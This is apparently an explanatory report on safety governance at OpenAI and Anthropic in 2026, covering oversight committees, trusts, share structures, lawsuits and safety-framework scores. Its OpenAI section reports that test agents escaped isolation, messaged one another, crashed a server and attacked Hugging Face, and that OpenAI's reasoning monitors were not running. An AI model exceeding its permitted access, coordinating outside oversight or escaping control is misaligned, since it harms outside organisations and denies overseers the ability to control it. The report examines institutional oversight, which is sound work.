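| May 12 | Agents that should have been isolated begin exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team notices as early as May but does not understand what it means. | OpenAI researchers' public accounts |
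| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to a test but advise that stopping the test is not required. | OpenAI's own account |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI repairs. | OpenAI's own account |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. | OpenAI's own account |
| July 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face. | OpenAI's own account |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI has not yet realized that its models were responsible. | Hugging Face's disclosure; press report citing unnamed sources |
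| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible, and also announces two new directors for both boards. | OpenAI's announcements |

Sixty days passed between the first messages and the attack. The staff who gave the advice of June 27 may have seen only a minor fault at the time, like many that any large software company deals with. The decision to resume testing on July 7 is harder to excuse, because by then the agents had crashed a server and OpenAI had linked suspicious activity to its tests. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain.

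OpenAI has also acknowledged that its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. Staff therefore had fewer warnings to pass on than the company had implied in its public statements about monitoring.

The public still does not know whether anyone told the SSC. Either the members knew and misjudged the danger when they allowed the tests to resume, or the company failed to inform the people whose job was to oversee its safety practices.

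This second failure could happen without an obvious breach of the agreement. Kolter has a right to the information that the PBC's directors receive, but no clause obliges staff to report an escaped model to those directors. If the warning stopped with a team of engineers or an executive, his right was useless. Another right to attend meetings would help much less in such a case than a written rule that staff must tell the SSC within a day whenever a model under test reaches the internet without permission.

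The quarterly reports to directors that California's SB 53 requires could also come too late, since less than three months passed between the first messages and the attack.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission, partly because of this incident. That charge is difficult to prove under the rule's text, because if no director took part in the decision to resume the tests, none could have put profit before the mission in making it. A failure to inform the board fits the known facts better and is just as serious.

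After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. This put the committee in a slightly awkward position, because its own performance was one of the things to investigate. On August 26 the company published a technical report, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. Neither the company nor Kolter appears to have explained publicly what the committee asked the investigators, what it concluded or whether it ordered any changes.

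In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", according to *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI). If the SSC ordered it, the pause would be much stronger evidence of the committee's influence than the two delays Kolter described. But OpenAI writes only that "we paused" and doesn't say whether the committee, the board or the executives made the decision.

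### Putting the five questions to the committee

The five questions for recognizing a substantive commitment have different answers before a release and during testing.

| Question | Before a release | During the tests of May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop the decision? | Yes | Probably, but the contract is not public |
| Learned in time? | Yes, at least for some models | Unknown |
| Can anyone overrule or remove the committee? | The Foundation's board could change its authority after notifying Bonta | The same |
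| Used at a cost? | It caused delays, but nobody outside knows what they cost | No known use before the attack |
| Same decision without the committee? | Unknown | Probably, since the tests continued |
| Basis | Signed agreement; Kolter's sworn testimony | Signed agreement; OpenAI's statements; Not For Private Gain |

The committee seems to work as a checkpoint before a release. There is no comparable evidence that it supervises how OpenAI develops and tests its models, the stage at which the July attack began.

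The fifth question also depends on what OpenAI's directors would do if safety became very expensive. According to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman imagined in an interview with Fortune telling investors that OpenAI had to make a decision "extremely against your financial interest right now" for the good of humanity. He said he would apologize and still try to make them a lot of money in future.

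Altman sits on both boards, so his answer in the interview is also a director's description of his role. He says he would put safety first, which is consistent with the agreement. But he presented this as a choice he might face one day in an exceptional moment, while the PBC's charter already forbids him to weigh investors' interests whenever he decides a safety matter as a director. A director who thinks of the rule that way may not apply it to a routine question about whether to restart a test. The interview is only the company's own account, and one answer about a hypothetical situation cannot establish what he believes.

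### California sues the company and the charity

When OpenAI completed its restructuring, California Attorney General Bonta said his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Just over a year later, on November 16, 2026, he sued both the Foundation and the PBC. He had opened a formal investigation in September and issued a subpoena (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

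California Attorney General Bonta blames the attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. Blaming the company's culture rather than a weak agreement also protects Bonta's reputation, because he negotiated the safety arrangements that were in force when the attack happened.

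If the figure of 80 is right, the question of what the SSC was told becomes much more important. The committee could have missed one strange episode through bad luck, but if it heard about few of the 80, the company had no working system for reporting losses of control to it. If it heard about most of them, the public would want to know why testing continued.

OpenAI disputes the suit's premise. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into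 other organizations' systems, but considers OpenAI's case the most serious. In his quoted remarks, Pusateri does not address the criticism of the SSC's staffing, its independence or what it knew.

Bonta's legal claims rest on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses generally. He could have brought such a case even if OpenAI had never signed an agreement with him. Most of OpenAI's 2025 promises concern who makes decisions and whom they must inform, so OpenAI can keep the committee, its chair and its powers as promised and still run a dangerous test.

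The agreement may also have given Bonta less information than he hoped. It requires senior PBC staff to be available to meet his office every quarter, and OpenAI to provide timely information about its operations for those meetings. But in the complaint he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand the SSC's minutes and the reports staff sent it, which would reveal more about the committee than anything OpenAI has published.

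Advocacy groups have gone to court as well. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026), also from November, names the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC as defendants, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. Tyler Whitmer, the first to sign Not For Private Gain's September report, is one of the groups' lawyers, so he is OpenAI's opponent in litigation and not a neutral auditor. His criticisms of the SSC should still be judged on their evidence, much of which comes from OpenAI's own documents.

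On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The SSC seems to lack full-time technical staff who do not work for OpenAI, and assessors like these could provide them. To do so, they would need to be able to take a warning straight to Kolter without first getting the agreement of the managers whose tests they are assessing.

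### The annual mission report

The PBC's annual report should be the easiest way for the public to learn what the committee does. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain reviewed its record in early September 2026. Searches after the restructuring's first anniversary on October 28 also found no report, though they may have missed one.

A missing report would not necessarily put OpenAI in breach. The agreement requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first. OpenAI could argue that it may complete a full year before starting the report on that year, though that argument will weaken with each passing month.

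Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had delayed models, how it learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack, and what money and staff it had. The campaign wanted specific figures so that outsiders could compare one year with the next. It also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon and whether its contractual rights would survive an IPO.

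OpenAI has no clear obligation to discuss the Safety and Security Committee in the report. The report has to demonstrate progress toward the mission, and the company could fill it with medical research, grants and free services. The public benefit corporation, rather than the committee or the Foundation, is responsible for publishing it, and the agreement does not require an outsider to check it.

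## Anthropic's trust, its founders and its public stockholders

No charity controls Anthropic, so its main structural safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose most of the company's directors. Since Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, the trustees have shared control with the company's seven co-founders, who hold just over half of the ordinary vote.

### How the Trust began

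The founders created the Trust in 2023, two years after starting the company. That July, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported that they were "ceding control of their corporate board" to a group of experts. They ceded it gradually, and in December 2023 a company spokesperson said the Trust chose one of five directors and would eventually choose three, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

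Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, recalled in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* that after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, he assured investors and clients that the same could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, disagreed, telling TheWrap that a similar dismissal could happen at Anthropic.

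Israel's answer was right for 2023, because one director out of five cannot dismiss anyone. The directors the Trust chooses can now form a majority, so Hadfield's answer fits the present structure better.

### The trustees and the directors they chose

The Trust took almost three years to reach that majority.

| Date | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Trust starts with five trustees and the right to choose one director. | Company statements |
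| December 2023 to April 2024 | Two of the five trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, leave. | Company statements |
| May 2024 | The Trust appoints Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, to the board. | Company announcement |
| May 2025 | It appoints Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix. | Company announcement |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, becomes a trustee. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson leave. | Company announcement |
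| April 14, 2026 | The Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan, and Anthropic says the Trust's directors are now a majority. | Company announcement |
| Early October 2026 | One of the Trust's four board seats is vacant, which leaves three of its directors on a board of six. | Independent account |
| October 21, 2026 | Christopher Stubbs becomes a trustee. | Company announcement |

Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust, answers "Kinda" when asked whether it really elects a majority of the board. He gives September 2027 as the promised deadline for that majority, and Anthropic met it 17 months early. But under the schedule Anthropic described in 2024, the Trust would have been entitled to three of five seats from November 2024, so the trustees seem to have left part of their power unused for more than a year.

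The majority lasted less than six months before the vacancy. The three remaining directors were probably Hastings, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three seats belonged to Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The South Korean newspaper Asia Today, in *클로드 개발사 앤트로픽, 제약사 노바티스 CEO 이사 선임…AI·건강 시너지*, named the Amodeis and Razavi as Narasimhan's fellow directors when he joined.

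Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Investors and the public have no say. The company's role slightly weakens the Trust's independence, because executives can comment on every candidate and the trustees may have to oppose those executives later.

The trust had four trustees after Stubbs joined. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. Ben Bernanke, who joined in July, used to chair the Federal Reserve. Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, so Cuéllar must have left within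 nine months of his appointment.

None of the four has made a career in AI safety. Stubbs, who comes closest, has written about why research that uses AI is hard to reproduce, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense. That experience should help him judge whether a safety test shows what its designers claim. Christiano was the only founding trustee who had done well-known technical research on making AI systems behave as intended, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

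thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". One could reply that trustees don't review models. They choose directors, and for that job a good judge of people may be more useful than a good programmer. The reply would be stronger if the trustees had chosen directors who understood the technology's dangers in detail. They have instead appointed executives from software, streaming and medicine, along with Liddell, if he was their choice. The director who knows most about the risks of Anthropic's models is still Dario Amodei, so the people who are supposed to check management depend on management to explain what they are checking.

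The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Their advice can change a decision, but the leaders are free to ignore it.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic described its shares in the registration statement for the listing, and press accounts of the statement agree on the main features.

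| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
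| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon, and a charitable fund | Almost nothing | Yes |
| T (a single share) | The Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |

General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Bercea explains that each founder still with the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and that a majority decides. Four founders can therefore outvote every other stockholder on these questions. Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce the 50.1%.

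Anthropic added this power late. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that a lawyer compared seven drafts of the registration statement and found no founder share in the first. In August, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to give its founders extra votes to protect them from outside stockholders.

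The Class F share has no expiry date, but it and the Class E shares disappear once most of the founders have gone. According to Reuters, the board would then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower and harder. The Trust would become much more powerful, because no founders would hold a majority of the remaining votes.

If the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as everyone else's shares. For example, if other stockholders split 60 to 40, so does the founders' 50.1%. The public would then decide the result, but seven founders cannot tie unless someone abstains.

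The founders also own ordinary shares. By Bercea's figures, they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares in September, including some stock options, which is more than the 1.127 billion Anthropic sold to the public.

Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. The charitable fund holds its shares as Class N, which has no general vote. An employee can therefore give away shares and keep some influence over the company's future.

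Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. Google and Amazon cannot vote against delaying a model, but they still have influence. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's computing services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses them, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. A long delay would reduce the revenue Anthropic needs to pay for these services.

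### Holding back a model against management's wishes

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. Its testers want two more months, but Dario Amodei wants to release it next week. All seven board seats are full. The four directors chosen by the Trust want to wait, and the other three support Amodei. The four directors could lose at several points:

1. They have to learn of the disagreement before the release, through a rule that brings the question to them or from someone willing to warn them.
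2. They have to win the vote. Four of seven is enough. With one of the Trust's seats vacant, the vote would be three to three, the motion to delay would fail, and Amodei could go ahead.
3. Amodei has to obey. If he refuses, the same four directors can dismiss him as chief executive, though he would still be a director and a large stockholder. He might lose his vote in Founder LLC, depending on how its rules treat a founder who no longer works for the company.
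4. The founders can use the Class F share to replace the three directors the Trust does not choose. That would achieve nothing here, because those three already support Amodei. It would matter if one of them had supplied the fourth vote for waiting.
5. The founders can try to undo one of the Trust's four appointments. If they succeed and fill the seat with an ally, the board will favor release by four votes to three.
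6. Amodei can appeal to the trustees, who can remove any of their four directors. If they think the directors have misjudged the danger, the delay ends.
7. All seven founders can ask the stockholders to dissolve the Trust.

The last three steps would probably take weeks or months, so a two-month delay could be over before anyone reversed it. The directors are therefore in a fairly strong position to impose a short pause, but a weaker one to cancel a profitable model for good, because the founders would have time to use every route to reverse that decision.

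If the four directors chosen by the trustees side with management, the trustees would have little time to replace them before a release. They could remove all four and appoint people who favor a delay, but they would have to find those people, persuade them to join in the middle of a dispute and brief them before the release. The Trust has never filled its seats nearly that quickly. Its power is much better suited to shaping the board over several years than to stopping a particular model.

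Employees could also end the dispute without a vote, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. Even if the four directors won every formal step, they could give in if most of the researchers threatened to follow Amodei to a new company.

### How the founders and stockholders can overrule or dissolve the Trust

Press accounts of these powers differ, partly because they describe different actions.

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of stockholders with voting rights, so any one co-founder can block the dissolution.

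Jesse Fried, the Harvard professor who has warned that mission guardians can be too powerful, describes a more limited way to weaken the Trust. In a New York Times article, also published in The Irish Times as *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), he says a committee controlled by the founders can help to overrule one of the Trust's four appointments. This may be why thezvi calls one of the four seats "trickier" than the others.

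If the founders can block the Trust's choice for that one seat, the Trust securely controls three of the seven seats and the founders control three. Whoever holds the seventh decides any dispute between them. The Trust would then elect a majority under the normal procedure, but not in a serious conflict.

| Action | Who has to agree | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Overrule one of the Trust's four appointments | A committee the founders control has a part in it; the other conditions are unclear | Fried, in The Irish Times |
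| Dissolve the Trust | All seven founders and a majority of voting stockholders | NPR |
| Overrule the Trust more generally | The founders together with employees | thezvi's reading of the October filing |
| Before the listing: change the Trust without the trustees' consent | A large majority of stockholders, which Anthropic had not disclosed | Fried and Reiter |

The most important uncertainty is whether the founders' 50.1% counts in the stockholders' vote on dissolution. If it does, the founders already have a majority if they all agree, and requiring a majority of stockholders adds nothing. Otherwise, they need support from other people. thezvi's mention of employees suggests that the 50.1% does not count, since founders with that share of the vote would not need employees' help. The Class E shares, which carry votes only on a few special matters, probably exist at least partly for a decision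 like this one.

If employees hold the deciding votes, the rule linking Class E votes to charitable pledges helps the Trust a little. The employees with the most votes would be people who have promised to give away a large part of their shares, and they may care more about the mission than their colleagues do. But they would be voting against seven founders whom most of them chose to work for.

The listing seems to have changed who can end the arrangement. Previously, a large enough majority of stockholders could end it without the founders' unanimous consent. According to NPR, outside investors can no longer end it alone, however many of them agree. This protects the Trust from market pressure but removes much of the "kill switch" that Fried and Idan Reiter had praised.

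Anthropic would still differ from an ordinary corporation if the Trust were dissolved. Reuters reports that directors would have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. They would still have a duty to balance safety against profit, but the outside trustees could no longer replace them for doing it badly.

### The safety and risk committee and the controlled-company exemption

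The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither works for Anthropic, so they can question executives without risking their jobs. Narasimhan is a physician as well as a chief executive. When he joined the board, Daniela Amodei praised his part in the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Asia Today. Drug companies must prove that a product is safe enough before selling it, so his experience is useful on a committee that may have to ask why a test is incomplete.

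Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it has no known power to stop a release. It may be able to ask for information and make recommendations, as board committees usually can, but it would need two more votes to win a decision of the full board.

Companies listed on Nasdaq must normally have a majority of independent directors and let those directors control pay and nominations. A "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, is exempt. Reuters reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

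Reuters and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* attribute the exemption to the Trust's power over the board. The lawyer writing for The Legal 500 links it to the founders' share, which Anthropic issued just before the offering so that it would qualify from the first day. If the first, more common account is right, Anthropic has used an independent trust's power as the legal reason for letting one of its own executives help nominate directors.

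The exemption matters more for the other directors and the general running of the board than for the Trust's secure seats, which the Trust can still fill with whomever it likes. Daniela Amodei's place on this committee matters much more if it is the committee that can help to overrule the Trust's fourth appointment.

### Do the founders protect the mission or threaten it?

The founders argue that the stock market would otherwise push Anthropic to take risks. According to The Straits Times, the company called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a draft of the filing. They left OpenAI together and have stayed together since. The seven founders also share power, whereas Meta and SpaceX are each controlled by one person. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so each would gain less personally from a rushed release.

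The founders' control protects Anthropic from some dangers. Hedge funds cannot buy enough shares to elect the three remaining directors or win a vote demanding faster releases, and investors who bought shares in November cannot vote the founders out for delaying a model. UA.News reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the structure could make it harder to force an unwanted merger or remove directors.

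But the Trust's four seats already stopped investors from taking over the board. The founders' share adds protection mainly for the other three seats and for general votes, and it gives the founders, who also run the company, a majority they can use in disputes with anyone. In the dispute over the two-month delay, the chief executive is the one pressing for release, so protecting management from investors does nothing to protect the public.

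Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, makes this criticism most directly. He told NPR that in a fight over whether to run more safety tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Fried also regards the new arrangement as a diluted version of the Trust. His view is consistent with his earlier paper on the danger of guardians whom nobody can remove, because he wanted investors to have a check on the guardians, and Anthropic has given the most important checks to the founders.

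Tallarita also expects the share price to influence decisions. He says that if Anthropic gives up revenue for safety, the price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Investors have few votes, but employees lose wealth directly when the price falls. By NPR's figures, about 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of roughly $44 million each. A 10% fall after a delayed release would cost them about $23 billion. Employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so the value of most of their shares still depends on later prices.

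Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. After giving the pledged 80% to charity, a founder would still have at least $4 billion. The pledge also gives founders a respectable reason to care about the share price, because a higher price means more money for the causes they support.

Dario Amodei told NPR and others at the listing that a stronger financial position would strengthen the company's resolve. The claim has some merit, because Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before it sold any shares to the public. A company with that much money does not have to please investors to survive the next few months, and OpenAI's directors had no such reserve in 2023. But thezvi estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so although it can afford to delay one model, it cannot stop growing for long.

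The founders' control works well as a safeguard when they are cautious, because they can hold back a model and ignore investors' complaints. The Trust is meant for when the founders have become too eager or have convinced themselves that the danger is small. That is also when they have the most reason to use their powers against the Trust.

### Has the Trust ever changed a decision?

No public evidence shows that the Trust has made Anthropic do anything its leaders did not already want to do. There is no known case of the trustees removing a director, or of directors they chose outvoting management. Anthropic's executives have not testified about the Trust under oath, and no outside inquiry has examined it, so the public knows less about its influence than about the influence of OpenAI's committee.

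The best candidate for a decision changed by safety commitments is the delayed release of Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would restrict access to the model. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to general users, but kept the original restricted to selected partners. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders had helped them delay the release.

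Gadinis is an outside expert, and NPR does not report any specific step the Trust took. If the founders already wanted to restrict the model, the trustees' agreement may have made the decision easier without changing it. Gadinis also pointed out that Anthropic felt it was "leading the pack" at the time. A company with the best model loses less by waiting, and customers who might attack its rivals' software also endangered its own reputation.

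Anthropic made a decision with more serious consequences during negotiations with the Pentagon, when it resisted letting the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The talks broke down in February 2026, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. NPR's report does not describe the Trust as having any part in the decision. If the founders made it on their own, it supports their claim that they can resist pressure, but it is not evidence that the trustees could make them resist it.

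The Trust has changed who sits on the board, but Anthropic would probably have appointed some well-known outsiders before listing its shares anyway, as most large companies do. Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell are the kind of people an ordinary board might recruit. The trustees' influence would be easier to see if they had chosen someone the executives did not want.

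## Published safety policies that were kept, changed or dropped

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the Trust has changed a decision. Published safety policies are easier to check, because anyone can compare what a company promised with what it did, or an old version of a policy with the new one. The most important of these policies are safety frameworks, in which developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

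### How researchers score the policies

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving 0% if the company did not mention the subject. One criterion was a clear statement of how much risk the company would accept. A firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider". The researchers gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them).

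Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades. But a company that adopted the best existing passage for each criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Most companies therefore lacked promises that at least one competitor had made.

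| Developer | Overall | Governance | Board-level risk oversight | Oversight body outside the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% or less | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less | 0% |

OpenAI scored 90% for board-level oversight because its framework lets the Safety and Security Committee demand reports and lets the board reverse executives' decisions. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy and receives the main safety reports, but the framework named no risk committee. Anthropic earned its 75% for the Trust, which also receives those reports. It also scored well for letting staff report breaches anonymously, and to the directors if the report concerns the executive in charge of the policy.

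OpenAI's zero in the last column is misleading. The score is accurate for the company's April 2025 framework, which described the SSC as a committee of OpenAI's own board. But OpenAI has since restructured, and a nonprofit now supervises the company through the SSC.

No company scored above 50% on the promise most likely to cost it money, which is to stop work when its safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model with critical capabilities, but did not promise to withdraw one it had already released. Anthropic promised to pause training. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could continue if a rival's model were equally dangerous. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down.

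In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used only public information to score 16 companies on the promises they made to the Biden administration from 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would also have scored zero.

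The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, bases its AI Safety Index on a wider mix of evidence, including companies' safety research. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D.

### What a score leaves out

A framework's score can show that a promise exists and is specific enough for outsiders to notice if the company breaks it, but not that the promise ever affected a decision. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, but Stelling and colleagues note that the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results.

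They also scored whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can earn a high mark for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that no model crosses it in time. Conversely, a careful company that publishes little will look worse than it is.

Rankings also depend on what the researchers count. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study because its framework used firmer language. AI Lab Watch, which considered a broader range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which finished third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's marks.

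A high score can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic ranked first based on version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

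Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally, and promises to stay in line with them only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is widest for a model that could do the work of a large team of top researchers. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model be required to make a strong argument that even the most capable governments could not steal and misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, fuller records of how it develops AI, systematic tests of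 its models' behavior, and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. If it does all this and still cannot make the strong argument, the policy no longer commits it to stopping.

Anthropic's first reason was that a company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Finally, it said that one company might be unable to build some safeguards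 alone, and cited a report in which the research organization RAND calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The last reason is weaker than it looks. The old policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could keep that promise even if nobody could build the safeguards, and that is exactly when the promise matters. The case for the change therefore depends on the argument about rivals. That argument may be right, but any developer that considers itself more responsible than its competitors can use it, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

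The old promise was also less absolute than its opening sentence suggests. Stelling and colleagues point out that version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had built an equally dangerous model without them. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. In version 3.0, Anthropic made this exception the general rule.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticized Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Dario Amodei replied at length, listing decisions in which Anthropic had put other concerns first, including strict filtering of biological questions and the delayed release of Mythos. thezvi accepts that the company gave up a good deal in these decisions but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several of them. Even if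 Amodei is right about all of them, he has shown only that Anthropic sometimes chooses caution, whereas a binding promise is meant to protect the public when the company would rather not be cautious.

The change became more important within months. In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold for automated research at a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In November the nonprofit METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The threshold is measured against the 2018–2024 pace and METR's figure against the pace a year earlier, so the figure does not establish that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands.

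### What the board and the Trust could do about it

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, and the company had to consult the Trust. The trustees could advise against version 3.0 but could not veto it, and the directors they had chosen were not yet a majority of the board. The company did not describe the board's vote or the trustees' advice when it announced version 3.0, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone objected.

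Anthropic says that since version 3.2, dated April 29, the trustees can request an outside review of its risk reports and must approve the reviewers, and that the company has to brief them regularly. These changes make the trustees less dependent on management for information, and a critical review would give them independent grounds for replacing directors.

Anthropic kept revising the policy and reached version 3.4 on July 8. Frequent changes make a policy harder to follow, although Anthropic publishes a log of its changes. Stelling and colleagues complain that without such logs, and reasons for each change, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weaker promise.

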